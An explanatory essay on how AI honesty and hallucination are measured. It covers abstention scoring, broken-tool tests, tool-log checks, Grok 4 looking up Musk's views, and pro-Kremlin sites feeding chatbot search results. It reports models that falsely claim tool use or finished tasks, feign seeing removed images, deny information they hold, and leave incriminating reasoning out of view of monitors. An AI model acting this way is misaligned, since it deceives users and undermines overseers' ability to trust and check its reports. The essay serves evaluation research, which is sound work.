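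The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers only conversations in which users had reported errors. OpenAI measured whether the model made any error and whether it repeated the reported one. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, but OpenAI doesn't give separate results for search on and off. The improvement could therefore come from knowing more, searching better or expressing doubt more often. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

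### Fewer errors without more admissions of ignorance

Search can lower the error rate without making the model any better at recognising what it doesn't know. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. Without search, it gets 50 right and 40 wrong, and declines 10. With search, it gets 90 right and 8 wrong, and declines 2. Its error rate falls from 40% to 8%, but in both cases it declines 20% of the questions it can't answer correctly (10 of 50 without search and 2 of 10 with it).

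More generally, if *a* is the share of questions the model answers correctly and *d* is the share of the remaining questions that it declines, then

share of wrong answers = (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)

Search mainly raises *a*, while better recognition of ignorance raises *d*. If a company reports only the share of wrong answers, readers can't tell which one changed. The difference matters when the search tool fails or no page has the answer, because the user then depends on the model to indicate that it lacks the answer.

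OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show this more clearly. The models had no web access. The "Declined" column covers answers that were neither right nor wrong, and the last column is *d*.

| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) | Declined when not right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 55 | 40 | 5 | 11 |
| o3 | 54 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Thinking mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 67 |
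| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 1 |

GPT-5 Thinking mini and o4-mini knew similarly little, but o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5 Thinking knew far more than its mini version but was much worse at declining to answer when it didn't know. A test with search on could hide both differences if the models found most of the answers online.

Scoring by accuracy alone rewards guessing, since a wrong answer costs no more than "I don't know". Some closed-book tests therefore subtract points for errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *λ* points and declining scores 0, a model that has probability *p* of being right should answer only when

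*p* > *λ* / (1 + *λ*)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the assistant should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of 2, the threshold is 67%.

Anthropic reports that Opus 5 had a net score of 0.49 on AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test from Artificial Analysis, with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer. It also reports that Opus 5's accuracy was 11% higher than Opus 4.8's and its hallucination rate 6% higher. If both figures are percentage points, the share of questions the model declined fell by 17 points and its net score rose by 5 points. With a penalty of 2, the net score would have fallen by 1 point. Whether Opus 5 improved therefore depends on how much wrong answers harm the user, and even a penalty of 2 may be too low for questions about drug doses, though it may be too high for trivia.

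Other recent Claude models also combine more knowledge with frequent wrong answers. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but 15th on a measure of how often models avoid giving a wrong answer when they can't give the right one. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5, gave more right and more wrong answers, and had a slightly lower net score.

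A wrong answer on these tests doesn't prove dishonesty, because the model may have been confident in it. A refusal can be dishonest. If a model declines a question because its system prompt forbids the topic, but tells the user it doesn't know the answer, it misrepresents its own knowledge and still avoids the penalty for a wrong answer.

### Tests with a broken search tool

Assistants also make claims about what they did, such as "I searched the web and found no recent changes". To test these claims, a developer can give the model a question that requires search and make the search tool fail. The model should then report that it couldn't search. Because the developer caused the failure, they know what happened.

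In 2025, OpenAI tested how GPT-5 responds when its tools are broken. Earlier models would invent information when their browsing tool was unreliable. During training, OpenAI disabled tools or made them return error codes, and rewarded GPT-5 for admitting that it couldn't complete the task. OpenAI classed 11% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses in the test as deceptive, compared with 61% of o3's. This is strong evidence that GPT-5 Thinking is more honest than o3 when tools are broken, but weaker evidence about its honesty in general, because OpenAI had trained it on similar situations.

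Progress on this test then almost stopped. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that when every call to the browsing tool returned an error, the deception rate was 9.4% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 9.1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

A related test shows how an instruction can cause an answer that looks dishonest. OpenAI asked GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking about images that it had removed. When the prompt set strict rules for the answer's format, such as "Only output an integer", GPT-5.2 Thinking answered as if it could see the image in 88.8% of cases, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. With looser rules, the rates were 54% and 34.1%. OpenAI explains that the model prioritized the format over admitting the problem. This accounts for some of the increase but not all, since the rate also rose when the model had room to explain. Evaluators should always let the model report a failure, or they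 will partly measure how strictly it follows instructions.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on tasks that would normally need search, but made the search tool unavailable. It counted a failure whenever the final message didn't acknowledge that the tool was unavailable. This rule is stricter than counting only false claims, because a model that answers correctly from memory still fails if it doesn't mention the problem. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was ten times Astra's.

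OpenAI left out the developer prompt that its own products use to discourage such deception, so the result applies to the model without that prompt, and ChatGPT may do better. A model may also behave better if it recognises that it is being tested, and even an injected date can reveal a simulation.

### Why claims about tool use need a log

False claims about tools also occur outside tests designed to provoke them. According to OpenAI, o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, reported finishing tasks it hadn't finished and invented past experiences. OpenAI had another model read the reasoning behind a large set of conversations representative of real use, and that model flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's as deceptive.

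OpenAI later reported deception rates in real use of 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. These figures include invented citations, overconfidence, and lies about which tools the model ran or what they returned, among other kinds of deception, so they don't measure how common false claims about tool use are on their own.

The monitor also makes mistakes. On OpenAI's set of deceptive and honest conversations, 81% of the responses it flagged were deceptive, and it caught 84% of the deceptive ones. If deception was rarer in real use than in that set, a larger share of its flags would have been false alarms. Newer models can be harder to monitor. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

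A tool log gives more direct evidence. Suppose an assistant writes "I checked the Opera House's website, and it opened in 1973". The answer would pass a factual test because the year is correct. If the log shows no attempt to open that website, the claim about checking it is false. If the log shows that the page returned an error, the assistant tried to check but misreported the result. To score such claims, an evaluator can list every action the assistant says it took, look for a matching call in the log and check what the call returned.

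This works only if the log is complete. Asking the assistant whether it searched is not enough, because its reports about its sources can also be wrong.

An evaluator who cannot see the tool log can instead publish a new web page, ask the assistant to summarise it, and check the page's server log. The page's address needs to be one that nobody has used or linked to, so that no search engine has a stored copy. If the assistant describes the page but the server received no request, the assistant must have made up the description.

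### Denying information in the hidden context

An assistant can also deny having information that the product gives it. In April 2023, users of Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, posted conversations in which it denied knowing their location and then recommended a nearby restaurant. Snap, Snapchat's developer, explained that My AI could use people's location if they had already shared it with Snapchat.

The denial was misleading about the product, but whether the model was dishonest depends on what was in its context window when it answered. If Snap had put the location in the prompt, the model denied something it could read. If a tool supplied the location only after the user asked about restaurants, the denial may have been true of the model at that point. The model may also have learned in training to say that it doesn't know where users are, regardless of what the prompt contains. The posted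 conversations don't show which explanation is correct.

An evaluator with an account could repeat the test with location sharing on and off. If the recommendations change with the setting but the denial doesn't, the denial is an unreliable description of the product. To judge the model, the evaluator would need the full prompt and a log of when the location arrived.

Operators may also tell a model not to volunteer its instructions. For example, xAI instructed Grok 4 in its system prompt not to mention its guidelines unless the user explicitly asked for them. A model can stay honest without mentioning its prompt, but not if it denies that the prompt exists.

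### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's posts

Evaluators often use opinion questions to measure political bias. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering them. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Its visible reasoning trace showed that it searched the web for Musk's stance, then searched his posts on X. It found 10 web pages and 19 posts, then answered "Israel".

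The answer could also change depending on what Grok searched for. Another user asked the same question, but Grok searched for its own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom one should support rather than whom Grok supported, it ignored the one-word limit, ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides.

The system prompt didn't mention Musk, and it instructed Grok to search for sources representing all sides of controversial questions. Willison guessed that Grok looked for Musk's opinion when asked for its own because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner. xAI gave a similar explanation a few days later, saying the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so it could align itself with the company.

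The trace is good evidence that Grok looked for Musk's views. It doesn't prove that those views determined the answer, because the model might have answered "Israel" without them. A tester could have checked by blocking Musk's posts and asking again several times. Without that check, the one-word answer is weak evidence of a political bias in Grok's weights, though it shows an answer that users of the product could get.

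xAI fixed the problem by changing the system prompt. Willison (2025) reproduces the new line, which requires answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of xAI, Musk or earlier versions of Grok. xAI made another change because Grok had searched the web for its own surname and picked up a meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". The new instruction told it not to trust outside sources about its identity and to avoid searching for them.

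A tester who compared Grok's opinions before and after the fix might think xAI had retrained the model, when it had changed only the system prompt. Even with the new instruction, the weights could still bias Grok towards Musk's views when it doesn't search, because his public statements may be in the training data. Closed-book tests through the API, without xAI's system prompt, would be a better way to look for that bias.

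### Two audits of Russian disinformation

A dispute about Russian propaganda also centers on the source of false answers. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that a network of pro-Kremlin websites called Pravda was influencing chatbots. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes 150 sites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers instead of producing their own.

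NewsGuard tested 10 chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* describes the design. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods 33% of the time, and seven of them cited Pravda articles as sources, according to Nukta's *Russian disinformation 'infects' AI chatbots, researchers warn*.

The term "LLM grooming", used for the suspected tactic, covers two routes. False stories could enter the training data and change the weights, which is the route Techdirt emphasises, or a search tool could retrieve them when a user asks a question. NewsGuard, quoted by Meduza (2025), describes the network as "deliberately infiltrating the retrieved data" of chatbots. The cited articles fit the second route better, because a link to a specific page usually comes from a search.

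Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked stories. Their study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, appeared in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. Only 5% of the responses repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). So at least 3% of the responses referred to such a site without repeating disinformation, perhaps to debunk it.

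Alyukov and colleagues mainly blame data voids, subjects with few reliable pages. A search on such a subject may return propaganda because little else matches the question. Some of their prompts came from NewsGuard. In an appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), they report that a question about whether Ukraine's president had banned the social network Truth Social produced no references to Pravda sites. Fact-checkers had covered that story, so reliable pages were available.

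The two audits could both be right despite the gap between 33% and 5%, because the teams used different chatbots, stories and dates. NewsGuard chose stories that Pravda had spread, so its rate is a poor estimate for questions about Russia in general. The Harvard study covered fewer chatbots and prompts, so it could have missed problems elsewhere. A model update could also affect the results. Alyukov and colleagues therefore ran a limited comparison of two versions each of ChatGPT and Grok in another appendix, *Model comparison* (2025).

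The two explanations are also compatible, because the data-void account explains why a page ranked highly, while grooming concerns why someone published it. A propaganda network could deliberately publish on subjects that reliable outlets ignore. Lawfare distinguishes deliberate attempts to corrupt chatbots from false stories that reach search results after wide republication, but a chatbot may retrieve the same page in either case.

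Asking the same questions with search off, or with only the Pravda sites blocked, would have helped show whether the false claims came from the weights or from search. The source affects the remedy, since an operator can remove a site from search much more easily than it can remove a belief from a trained model. Neither result would show that a chatbot had lied, since that would also require the chatbot to have believed the story was false.

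### Sorting news errors by cause

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study from Stanford and Together AI, sorted individual errors by cause. It tested six models, all with search on, on same-day news over two weeks in February 2026. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 2,100 questions, each with five possible answers, from BBC articles in six languages.

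Accuracy ranged from 69.0% for GPT-4o mini to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5 at 85.0%. The study describes these as production systems but tested them through the companies' APIs, so the apps may have performed differently. In a separate one-day test, removing the answer options lowered accuracy by 16 to 17 percentage points.

Three language models then classified the 1,497 errors by majority vote.

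| Cause | Errors | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search found nothing relevant, or too little | 581 | 38.8 |
| Search found a related source with different details | 490 | 32.7 |
| The answer had the wrong format | 137 | 9.2 |
| The model overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or beliefs | 123 | 8.2 |
| The model linked a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 67 | 4.5 |
| The model misread the right source | 49 | 3.3 |
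| The model confused dates or used old information | 27 | 1.8 |
| The model dropped a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 23 | 1.5 |

The first two causes account for 71.5% of the errors. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that searching, not reasoning, is the main weakness. The result only partly supports this, because the model writes the queries and chooses the sources. The labels are also uncertain. All three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, and in 9.4% of cases all three disagreed.

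Many of these errors don't indicate dishonesty. One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but English-language sources gave 10 to 12%, so a model that faithfully reported an English source would be marked wrong. On another question, the BBC gave the length of the border between India and Bangladesh as 2,500 miles. The usual figure of 4,096 kilometres matched a different option, which the test marked wrong although it was arguably the better answer.

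Errors in which a model overrides the evidence are the clearest sign that parametric knowledge affected an answer. They made up 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors and less than 10% of every other model's. Gemini 3 Pro still answered 93.7% of the questions correctly overall. Relying on its own beliefs may also have helped it reject bad pages, but a list of errors doesn't include those successes.

The researchers also turned search off for the questions about the United States and Canada. Accuracy fell by 31 to 46 points, to between 51% and 61%. Random guessing would score 20%, so the models apparently got many answers by combining older knowledge with clues in the question. Because the main test didn't offer "I don't know" as an option, it couldn't measure whether a model would report finding nothing.

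Another test did offer that option. The researchers changed a detail in real stories to create questions with false premises. For example, a question about an avalanche near Lake Tahoe described the six survivors but offered an answer that matched the nine victims. They tested each of four models on 100 such questions.

| Model | Noticed the false premise (%) | Final answer correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
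| Gemini 3 Pro | 80 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78 | 46 |
| Grok 4 | 59 | 70 |
| GPT-5 | 36 | 19 |

Grok 4 had the most correct final answers even though it noticed fewer false premises than Gemini or Claude. Suzgun and colleagues attribute this to better retrieval. Claude noticed the false premise but still chose a wrong answer on at least 32 of the 100 questions. The researchers counted a premise as noticed if the model flagged it in its reasoning, so a user who saw only the final answer could have missed the warning.
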